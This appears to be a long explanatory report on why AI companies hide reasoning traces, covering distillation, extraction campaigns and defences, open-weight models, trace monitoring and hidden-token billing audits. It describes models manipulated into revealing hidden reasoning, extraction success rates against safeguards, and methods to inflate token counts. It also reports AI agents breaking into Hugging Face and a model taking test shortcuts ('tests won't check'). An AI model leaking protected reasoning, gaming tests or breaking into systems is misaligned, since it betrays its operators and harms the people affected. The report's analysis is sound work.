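Every token contributes a term to the sum, so a long text provides more to learn from than a short one. Suppose a teacher solves 10,000 mathematics problems, writing a 9,000-token trace and a 300-token answer for each. The answers alone provide 3 million tokens for training a student, and adding the traces brings the total to 93 million, or 31 times as many. This ratio overstates the advantage, because much of a trace is repetition that the student could easily predict. But the trace also includes information missing from the answer. If the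 teacher used a shortcut to solve an integral, the answer may give only the value, while the trace shows how the teacher found and checked the shortcut.

A company without a teacher can use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each problem itself, and the only feedback on a long attempt is often whether the final answer was right. Feedback on every token is known as dense supervision. Lu (2025) argues in *On-Policy Distillation* that dense supervision makes training much more efficient in a variant of distillation where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

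Companies can also combine the methods. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a teacher model's output can help at several stages of training, from the first pass over huge amounts of text to later refinement. A copier would typically start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student model imitates the teacher's examples, and then improve the student further with reinforcement learning.

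### What students learned from traces in early 2025

DeepSeek showed how well this could work when it released R1 in January 2025. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, most of them with reasoning, and trained six smaller open-weight models on them without using reinforcement learning. One, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam that OpenAI had used to test o1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning alone, and it solved 47.0%.

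Far smaller datasets also worked. Within weeks, a team led from Stanford trained a model called s1 on 1,000 problems, with reasoning traces from a Gemini model that still returned them. s1 solved 50.0% of the AIME problems, up from 26.7% for the Qwen model it was built on. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) described the lesson of that month as "Model capabilities can be extracted in days".

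A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the Qwen model had presumably learned most of what it needed in earlier training. It may mainly have learned from the traces to work at length and check its results. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that researchers have found conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning does more for a model's reasoning, which makes it hard to say what makes a trace valuable.

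These early results show that traces are good training material. We can't tell from them how much hiding traces protects a model from being copied, because neither team compared training on exact traces with training on the answers and summaries that customers of closed models now receive.

### OpenAI's test of exact traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, tested how much more a student model learned when it had the teacher's exact traces. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see: the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools. The teacher's work consisted of programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know whether harmless work of this kind could pass on skills that are also useful for attacks.

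After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then gave the students some reinforcement learning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the fullest press account of the results, the exact-trace student was then ahead only at the largest inference budget tested, and the student trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets. The inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use on a task, which largely determines how much it can write.

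Other accounts are less complete. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". This fits OKDiario's version, but the article doesn't mention that the exact-trace student fell behind elsewhere. O'Shei reports that exact traces won after both stages and doesn't mention budgets, which overstates the result if OKDiario is right.

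Trace length may explain the reversal. A student that learns to imitate long traces may run out of budget before it finishes, while one trained on summaries may learn to reach an answer sooner. With enough budget, the longer reasoning would give better results.

The result suggests that exact traces may offer little lasting benefit to a competitor who wants a cheap assistant for everyday use. The competitor would run the model at modest budgets, where the student without the traces reportedly did better. But an attacker looking for a flaw in a bank's software might pay for the largest budget available, so the budget at which exact traces gave better results is also the one that matters most for safety. Their advantage might grow at budgets larger than those OpenAI tried, but one favourable result at the top of the range is weak evidence for that.

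The comparison also leaves out how much the baseline student had learned from the visible material. If answers, summaries and tool interactions had already passed on most of the teacher's skill, hiding the traces would protect only the rest. According to OKDiario, OpenAI concluded that the results suggest protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces deserve protection, and it chose the teacher, the student and the tasks. The reported reversal makes its findings somewhat more credible, since it weakens the company's case. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment with the same teacher because they don't have its traces, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Researchers could run a similar test with an open-weight teacher and write the summaries themselves.

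### Copying without the exact trace

The closest independent evidence came out two months before OpenAI's study. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually test defences too early, right after the student model has learned from the teacher, because a real copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning. When Javaheri and colleagues added that step, data easily available through companies' current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

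Both studies therefore suggest that reinforcement learning makes exact traces less important. A student model that starts from slightly worse examples can correct some of its weaknesses during this training. The studies differ on whether exact traces still give any advantage afterwards, possibly because they used different tasks, models or budgets.

A copier can also reconstruct something like the missing trace. In another experiment, researchers generated plausible traces from the answers and summaries of GPT-5 mini, a closed OpenAI model, and trained a small Qwen model on them. The Qwen model scored 77.6% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 56.8% for a model trained on the answers and summaries alone. On a benchmark drawn from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, it scored 42.3%, compared with 11.7% for the other model.

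These gains show that a student model benefits from seeing reasoning written out in full, so companies have good reason to think traces are valuable. However, the text doesn't have to be the teacher model's own. The false-trace experiments that Kambhampati and his co-authors described also suggest this. A company that hides its traces but sells detailed summaries may make copying harder without preventing it.

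### Protecting a business and protecting the public

One of the two reasons companies give for preventing distillation is that a competitor can cheaply acquire skills that the original company paid a great deal to develop. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. In January 2025, Sherry pointed out in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work* that distillation was nevertheless legal, and that OpenAI itself sold a tool for distilling its models into small ones for specific tasks. Some people also found OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek ironic, since authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission.

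The commercial stakes may be large, but traces account for only part of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. The benefit of following closely includes distillation of every kind, reading published research, adopting methods that others have shown to work and, in some cases, espionage. The estimate does not separate out how much of the American lead depends on hidden reasoning.

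Some competitors also have reasons not to copy. IT之家's Chinese-language article *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* quotes Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, explaining why the company's Seed team avoids distillation. Zhu conceded that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but said that adding several trillion tokens of distilled data improves a model so quickly that a team can no longer tell whether its own earlier work was any good. Zhu also expected traces to become stranger and less readable as models did more of their thinking outside the text, which would make the traces less useful to copy. ByteDance has an interest in presenting its models as original work, though its admission that it lags behind OpenAI and Anthropic is unflattering.

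Copying is a safety concern because a student model can acquire dangerous skills without its teacher's safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still look for flaws in a customer's own software. OpenAI fears that someone could train a student on thousands of these harmless sessions, then use it for attacks the original model would refuse to help with. OpenAI makes the same argument about biology, where a model that helps with legitimate research could also help someone develop a pathogen.

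Raw traces may carry an extra risk. OpenAI warned that someone could train a model on extracted reasoning without preserving the safeguards that apply to the original model's answers, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.8's hidden list of easily stolen cars is a mild example of the material such a model could learn from.

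The safety argument justifies hiding fewer traces than the commercial one does. A trace about changing a travel booking wouldn't help anyone attack a power station, but it might help a competitor build a better booking assistant. Attackers can also copy the same skills from the answers and tool interactions that companies sell, so the safety case for hiding a trace depends on how much the trace adds to those, and on whether attackers could get similar skills from an open-weight model. Both arguments lead a company to hide traces, so outsiders can't tell from the policy which one matters more to it.

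### Accusations of copying, and the replies

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had found evidence of distillation that seemed linked to DeepSeek, but it declined to give details. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, then one of OpenAI's main partners, had noticed a group they believed was connected to DeepSeek moving large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI was already hiding o1's traces by then. During the peer review of its R1 paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained text written by other AI systems.

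In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they were targeting Claude's abilities in programming, tool use and reasoning. Claude's raw traces were already hidden, so anyone running these campaigns evidently thought ordinary output was worth collecting in large quantities.

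OpenAI's most detailed accusation concerns hidden reasoning. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, said that an effort to extract protected traces had begun at a low volume in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. The company linked similar activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the operation by 28 July. The operators manipulated the models into revealing their reasoning and did not break the encryption.

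OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, though it couldn't tell whether a single actor was behind all the activity it had seen. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), and told the site it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It also did not disclose how often the attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

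Even if every request on those two days had produced a trace, the campaign would have collected about 2% as many examples as DeepSeek used for its distilled models, though still 16 times as many as were used for s1. It was therefore large enough to matter if it succeeded, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether it did.

Anthropic made a similar accusation that September. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic also said Moonshot had saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and recovered full traces from it. Similar accusations from two companies are stronger evidence than an accusation from one, but both compete with Moonshot and neither has let outsiders inspect its records.

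Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. That denial came before both September reports, so it doesn't address their specific claims. CyberScoop asked the company for comment on OpenAI's account but didn't publish a response.

The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* describes how the independent researchers who recovered hidden traces from encrypted blocks also looked for signs of copying in Kimi K3. They gave open-weight models 90 questions, together with the first few words of a closed model's trace, and compared how the models continued. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show this similarity to Claude.

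The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". For instance, Kimi K3 might have learned the style from traces that other people had collected. The similarity is still harder to dismiss than OpenAI's unsupported attribution, because other researchers can run Kimi K3 and look for the same patterns.

### How well companies can now protect hidden traces

OpenAI has since made its traces much harder to extract, at least in its own tests. It trained GPT-6.2 Astra to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and added classifiers that check both the requests and the model's output. It also tied each encrypted block more closely to the conversation that produced it. OpenAI tested these defences with automated attackers, built on six different models, that adapted to the system's responses.

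| Reasoning the attacker sought | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts needed for 1,000 traces, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 1,900; 500,000 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4,400; 111,000 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that each success yields one complete trace. On that basis, an attacker who wanted a dataset as large as s1's would now need at least 100,000 attempts, which would make the attacker much easier to notice. OpenAI also looks for networks of linked accounts and, according to OKDiario, has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year.

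An automated test can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the low rates may not last. Before the rates fell, OpenAI's attackers could recover GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from an earlier request more than half the time, even though the model came out after the July campaign. Hiding a trace had protected it much less than customers or competitors might have assumed.

The new protection creates a problem for legitimate developers. O'Shei explains that if an agent edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's system now drops all the reasoning that followed. A developer whose software shortens old messages to save money could lose the model's plan partway through a task.

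### Traces that people can read but models learn little from

Some researchers have tried to let companies show traces without giving competitors good training data. Savani and colleagues point out that the threat of distillation discourages companies from giving users access, so a defence that worked could benefit users as well as companies. Their method slightly changes the probabilities the teacher model uses to pick each token, with the aim of producing text that still leads the teacher to the right answer but trains a student badly.

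Simply making the teacher's choices more random does not achieve this. In the researchers' example, a teacher scores 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and a student trained on its text scores 52%. More randomness lowers the teacher's score by about 4% but hardly affects the student's. They therefore choose changes based on how these are likely to affect a student's training.

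With this method, the user sees what the model actually wrote while reasoning, but the model has to reason with slightly distorted text and may get more answers wrong. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes an alternative, *trace rewriting*, in which the teacher reasons normally and its trace is altered before anyone outside sees it, so readers don't see the original. One version uses a language model to rewrite the text while preserving its meaning, and another searches mathematically for changes that harm a stand-in student. The rewritten traces weaken students, and the teacher's answers stay correct.

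The researchers also adapted the method to hide a watermark in the trace, a pattern that could show up in a model trained on that trace. The watermark could provide the kind of evidence that the accusations against Moonshot lack, though it wouldn't stop anyone from copying.

A customer could still use a rewritten trace for some purposes. If the rewriting preserved the meaning, the travel assistant's trace would still show that it had read 03/04/2027 as 4 March. Rewriting is more likely to lose small details. For example, it might turn the forum agent's "Probably exact" into a plain statement without changing the apparent plan. For safety researchers, a rewritten trace would have the same weakness as a summary, because they couldn't tell whether the model or the rewriter had left something out. Nobody appears to have tested whether people can debug or judge answers as well with altered traces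 as with raw ones.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) argue that the same outputs that make a model useful to customers can make it easier to imitate. They model this as a contest between a provider, who must keep the model useful, and a copier, who adapts to whatever defence the provider chooses. A defence that stops a careless copier may therefore fail against one who knows about it.

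Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that looked effective immediately after distillation failed once the student model was also trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct an approximate trace. This is a serious problem for altered traces, because a version that a person can follow is likely to contain enough for another model to restate the reasoning more cleanly.

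They suggest looking for copying across whole batches of requests, much as OpenAI already looks for linked accounts. In *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), RAND doubts that technical measures alone can solve the problem, even if they make copying much more expensive or the copies much worse. Companies that are behind would still have a strong incentive to learn from better models, so RAND argues that governments might need broader policy tools.

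## Do open-weight models make withholding pointless?

Anyone who can't copy a closed model's traces can still copy DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's 2025 documentation expressly allowed customers to distil them. Critics of withholding argue more generally that anyone who wants to misuse traces can already get them from capable open-weight models, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Hiding one more model's traces would therefore prevent little harm, they argue, while its own users would lose a way to find errors.

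Open-weight models make withholding pointless only if their public traces can replace the hidden traces of other models. Someone who wants general instructions for a crime may not care which model supplies them. But a company that wants to learn how GPT-6 Astra solves problems its own model can't will want traces from GPT-6 Astra itself. The trace of a particular customer's session also has no public equivalent.

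Good open-weight models also make withholding less harmful to developers, because those who need traces can switch. This was hardly realistic in early 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. Chinese models' share of companies' token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Price probably explains much of that rise.

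Switching to an open-weight model doesn't help a developer who has to explain what a closed model did. If the London travel assistant runs on a closed model, its developer could send the same request to Kimi and read the trace, but Kimi might read the date correctly, and the developer would still not know why the assistant charged £40.

### What R1 changed at OpenAI

The best evidence that open traces can influence a closed company comes from early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Within three weeks, OpenAI began showing free and paying users a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had written on Reddit that showing the whole chain of thought "leads to competitive distillation". But he said that people wanted it, "at least power users", so OpenAI would look for a balance.

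The new display was still a summary. Jackson's *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (2025) cites an OpenAI representative, who said that an extra processing step simplified complicated passages, removed unsafe ones and translated the text into the user's language. The representative said the raw text stayed hidden because it was "hard to understand", whereas Weil had given distillation as the reason. Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes a post in which Noam Brown of OpenAI said these were not the raw chains of thought but called the change "a big step closer".

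OpenAI had a commercial reason to respond, because people liked R1's visible reasoning. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* called the feature a "surprise hit" and compared R1 to an assistant who tells you how they understood your request before starting work. An assistant like that would have told the London customer that it was moving her trip to 4 March.

Developers also liked R1 because its visible reasoning made errors easier to trace. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that o1 had been slightly better than R1 at handling messy data from the web, but that R1 was preferable for real applications for this reason. In one failed test, R1's reasoning showed that the fault lay in the software that fetched its data, not in the model. o1 gave a wrong answer and a vague account of how it had reached it.

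The same author then tried o3-mini's new display by asking the model to calculate the value of a portfolio that put $140 a month into seven large technology stocks, using a messy file that also listed other companies. The display showed which stocks the model counted, which it ignored and how it divided the money, and the author found this very helpful. This suggests that a detailed summary can recover some of the value of a raw trace. The article doesn't describe a failed run with the new display, which would have been a harder test.

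The timing and Weil's remark make it likely that R1 pushed OpenAI to show more, but OpenAI never released the raw text. Within months, Anthropic and Google had both replaced raw traces with summaries. R1's traces were public the whole time, so neither company can have thought this made withholding its own traces pointless.

### Do the leading open-weight models still show their reasoning?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see its reasoning trace, but the largest models need more computing power than most people have. RedMonk considers Kimi K3 too big to run locally. Many customers therefore use a hosting service, which decides what to show them.

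DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a hosted service that returns V4 Pro's chain of thought. Xiaomi, which makes the open-weight MiMo models, evidently returns reasoning too, because developers have to send it back. According to Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, the service returns an error if an agent that has used tools leaves its earlier reasoning out of a later request. Moonshot AI also requires developers to send back the reasoning from its K3 models. NVIDIA, which lists Kimi K3 in its catalogue, explains that the model was trained with its earlier thinking preserved, so it needs that text to continue properly.

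A company that wants this text back has to send it first, but it could send an encrypted block instead, as OpenAI does, so the requirement doesn't guarantee that traces will stay readable. In a July 2026 guide, Moonshot AI stated that its older K2.7 Code model "always emits" reasoning, but that the newer K3's reasoning "may be returned". The less definite wording for K3 could be a step towards withholding, or it could allow for replies that contain no reasoning.

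It is less clear whether GLM's reasoning is visible. In a comparison table, Tencent Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's models and returns their reasoning, groups GLM with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and writes that most of these models do not expose their reasoning. This is a generalisation about the group, and it doesn't establish what Z.ai, GLM's developer, itself returns.

If Moonshot or Z.ai hid the traces in its own service, another host could run the published weights and show the traces. The open-weight argument would weaken more if companies stopped publishing weights. Meta has moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3. RedMonk found that companies now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites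 a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they have announced no final policy.

Companies have so far continued to release open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that in November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral published those of Large 4. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

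### Harm to readers and private data

For a reader looking for dangerous information, public traces are a fairly good substitute for hidden ones. A trace can contain details that the answer leaves out, as Claude Opus 4.8's list of easily stolen cars did. But someone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing and then ask for the details directly, without searching a trace for them.

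Even without retraining, some open-weight models answer requests that closed ones refuse. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help defending itself, so it used the open-weight model GLM instead. Hugging Face had a good reason to ask, but an attacker could use the same model.

Critics of open-weight releases have concentrated on what the models can do. One critic, Papadatos, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an example from October 2026, when GLM 5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Someone could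 use such an attack without reading any of the model's reasoning.

These critics focused on capabilities, though they had every reason to mention harm from public traces if they knew of any. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence because a person who learned something dangerous from a trace would be unlikely to report it. The argument also covers only what open-weight models can already produce, and a hidden trace from a stronger model might contain a method of attack that is beyond them.

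Open-weight models' public traces don't protect the privacy of a closed model's users. If a closed model repeats a customer's password in its hidden reasoning, access to DeepSeek's traces doesn't make the password any safer or help the customer find and delete it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The general technique is no longer secret. Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, anyone has been able to read how a reasoning model checks its work and abandons a bad approach, and DeepSeek also published how it trained the model. But competitors still can't see how a stronger closed model solves problems that open-weight models get wrong. The value of keeping that reasoning secret depends partly on how far behind the open-weight models are.

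Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, an early version of o1. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. After a release, the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

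Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, where OpenAI says it worries most about copied skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 has since taken the lead among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index.

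| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
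| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The real gap may be larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. The private results could exaggerate the gap, though, if testers ran the open-weight models through hosts that made them perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that standardised tests are also limited because they give models a simple setup, without the programming tools that companies train them to use.

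The effect of a lag of several months on copying depends on who is copying. A small team that wants to teach a weak model to reason can use DeepSeek's traces, so it is hardly affected when a closed company hides its own. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, already leads the open-weight models on Raschka's index, so any stronger teacher is a closed model. Public traces therefore don't remove the commercial reason for withholding, although it remains uncertain how much an exact trace adds to the output that customers can already see.

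The safety case for preventing copying is similar. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox show that hiding traces can't keep serious hacking skills out of reach, but it might delay the spread of newer ones. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its testing when two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026. A few extra months after such a jump would give defenders time to fix their software. But nobody has measured how much of open models' current lag is due to hidden traces rather than better chips, more data or more researchers.

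### Have public traces stayed readable?

A company that hides traces to protect monitoring is trying to avoid pressure to clean up its own model's reasoning. DeepSeek's openness doesn't relieve that pressure, so the open-weight argument has little force here. But open-weight models do offer a partial test of OpenAI's prediction that showing traces leads companies to polish them. DeepSeek's traces have been public for almost two years, so if polishing happens quickly, they should be bland by now.

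The traces that Wang and colleagues collected from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 2026 included candid remarks about shortcuts, such as "tests won't check". A company polishing traces for its customers would probably have removed such a remark first. But the researchers studied programming mistakes, and candour about a shortcut doesn't show that a model would be equally candid about deceiving someone.

Hidden traces are not always easier to read than public ones. GPT-5 wrote at least one in broken fragments, although customers never saw its traces. R1's public traces are clear, but DeepSeek had rewarded it for readable and harmless reasoning, so their clarity may come from that training. Comparing a few models from companies with different training methods can't isolate the effect of showing traces to users. A fair test would need two copies of one model, trained alike except that user reactions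 to the trace could influence only one of them.

### Can researchers study open-weight models instead?

Companies that withhold traces can also use open-weight models to defend the practice. They can argue that if DeepSeek's and Moonshot's traces are public, safety researchers can study those and don't need traces from closed models.

For some research, open weights are better than access to a closed model's traces. Outsiders can correct a model's false belief and replay the run, as Wang and colleagues did. They can retrain the model to see whether it learns to hide its cheating, which no company would let them do with its main product. Downloaded weights also stay available, whereas OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents that METR investigated.

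Experiments like these can show that something is possible and suggest how it happens, but they can't show how often it happens in a different model. A researcher who used R1 to predict how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints in Anthropic's experiment would have overestimated the rate by more than half.

Closed models also differ from one another. The recovered traces of GPT models contained more broken text than those of Claude or Gemini. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had gained much more control over its trace, while Google DeepMind found no such gain in its own model. The main obstacle to applying findings from one model to another is therefore that each company trains its models differently, so opening one closed model's traces would not settle the question for the rest.

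Even if researchers knew exactly how faithful Kimi's traces were, they couldn't easily tell whether a stronger model's would be better or worse, because more powerful models have looked more faithful at Anthropic but less monitorable at OpenAI.

Even a study of a company's own open-weight models could miss behaviour that appears only in its more capable closed models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families but reserve their most capable systems for services they control. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0, with slightly overlapping margins of error. That gap is wider than the 8 points between the open-weight and closed leaders in early 2026.

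The lag also delays warnings. If open-weight models reach a given capability four months after closed ones, researchers who study only open-weight models may discover a new kind of misbehaviour months after customers began encountering it in closed models. In July 2026, for example, nobody could have learned from Kimi's traces why OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

Kimi K3 might be a partial exception to this. Its reasoning closely resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain prompts. If it learned from their traces, some findings about its reasoning might also apply to those two models. Outsiders can't tell how much it learned from the traces, partly because, as Sequoia Capital points out, published weights don't show what data a model was trained on.

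### When the reasons for withholding expire

The older a closed model gets, the more open-weight models weaken some of the reasons for hiding its reasoning. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1's release, it matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. Competitors could then learn from the readable reasoning of a model about as capable overall, so Anthropic had less to lose by showing Fable 5.1's. For cybersecurity tasks, the same logic would suggest waiting at least six or seven months before showing the reasoning, and longer if the closed model still had dangerous skills that open-weight models lacked.

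Open-weight models also weaken the argument that traces should be hidden because they may contain dangerous text, at least for ordinary subjects such as travel bookings or school mathematics. A trace on these subjects is unlikely to contain anything that a criminal couldn't get elsewhere. For a new model with unusual skills in hacking or biology, the risk is still a good reason to filter the dangerous passages, but not to hide every trace.

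The monitoring argument still applies after an open-weight model catches up, because it concerns how a company will train its next model. Customers' complaints about today's traces could lead the company to train that model to produce more presentable ones, whatever DeepSeek publishes. The privacy argument still applies too, because a customer's password is as sensitive in an old trace as in a new one.

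## Who has a claim to see raw traces, and can access be limited to them?

A customer checking a bill, a person refused a loan and a safety evaluator might all ask to see a model's reasoning. A reliable token count would satisfy the customer and a plain explanation might satisfy the loan applicant, but the evaluator usually needs the raw trace. Companies could therefore meet these claims while showing raw traces to only some people, if limited access avoids the harms they fear from wider exposure.

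### Customers who pay for hidden tokens

Paying customers can argue that they bought the text. In *Massive Regression*, one user complained about the "unfairness of charging for thought tokens you can't even see".

Suppose the travel company pays $25 per million output tokens, which was Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its assistant handles 100,000 booking changes a month and writes 180 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token reply for each. That comes to 18 million reasoning tokens, which cost $450, and 2 million reply tokens, which cost $50. The company can count the reply tokens itself, but it has only the provider's count for the reasoning tokens, which make up 90% of the $500 output charge.

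Nobody appears to have caught a major provider inflating its token counts, though customers would be unlikely to notice. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that audits are urgently needed and must work without the full trace, since providers won't release it. Researchers have since proposed several such audits.

In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the hidden trace into blocks and commits to them with digital fingerprints. A trusted auditor samples some blocks and checks whether each block's tokens fit the block as a whole and whether the block is related in meaning to the answer. In the paper's own tests, this detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead uses a model to estimate, from the request and the answer, how much reasoning the task should have taken. The auditor flags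 bills that are far from the estimate.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest provider could defeat both audits. They beat the first by adding copies of the genuine trace, which were as relevant to the answer as the original. This inflated the count by 1,469% on average, enough to turn a $100 bill for reasoning into about $1,569. Rejecting exact duplicates reduced the inflation only to 687%, because a few extra tokens made each copy look new. They beat the second audit by rewriting answers in a longer style, which raised the estimated amount of reasoning by 30%, or by 247% when the provider also supplied the auditor's training data.

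Showing customers the trace would prevent the crudest fraud, since they could see the repeated text. But Hoque and colleagues could still over-report token counts by about 51% in an audit where the user sees all the reasoning, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. For example, "Booking" might be one token or two, and the reader can't tell which the model produced.

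The billing claim therefore requires a count that the provider can't manipulate, not access to the raw trace. Hoque and colleagues suggest verifying the count with secure hardware that certifies what it ran, cryptographic proofs, or an outside party that runs the request again. A customer who wants to know whether the reasoning was worth paying for has a better case for reading the trace, but this is the same as the debugging argument.

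### People affected by an automated decision

Suppose a bank uses a reasoning model to refuse someone a loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a February 2025 case from Austria, where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

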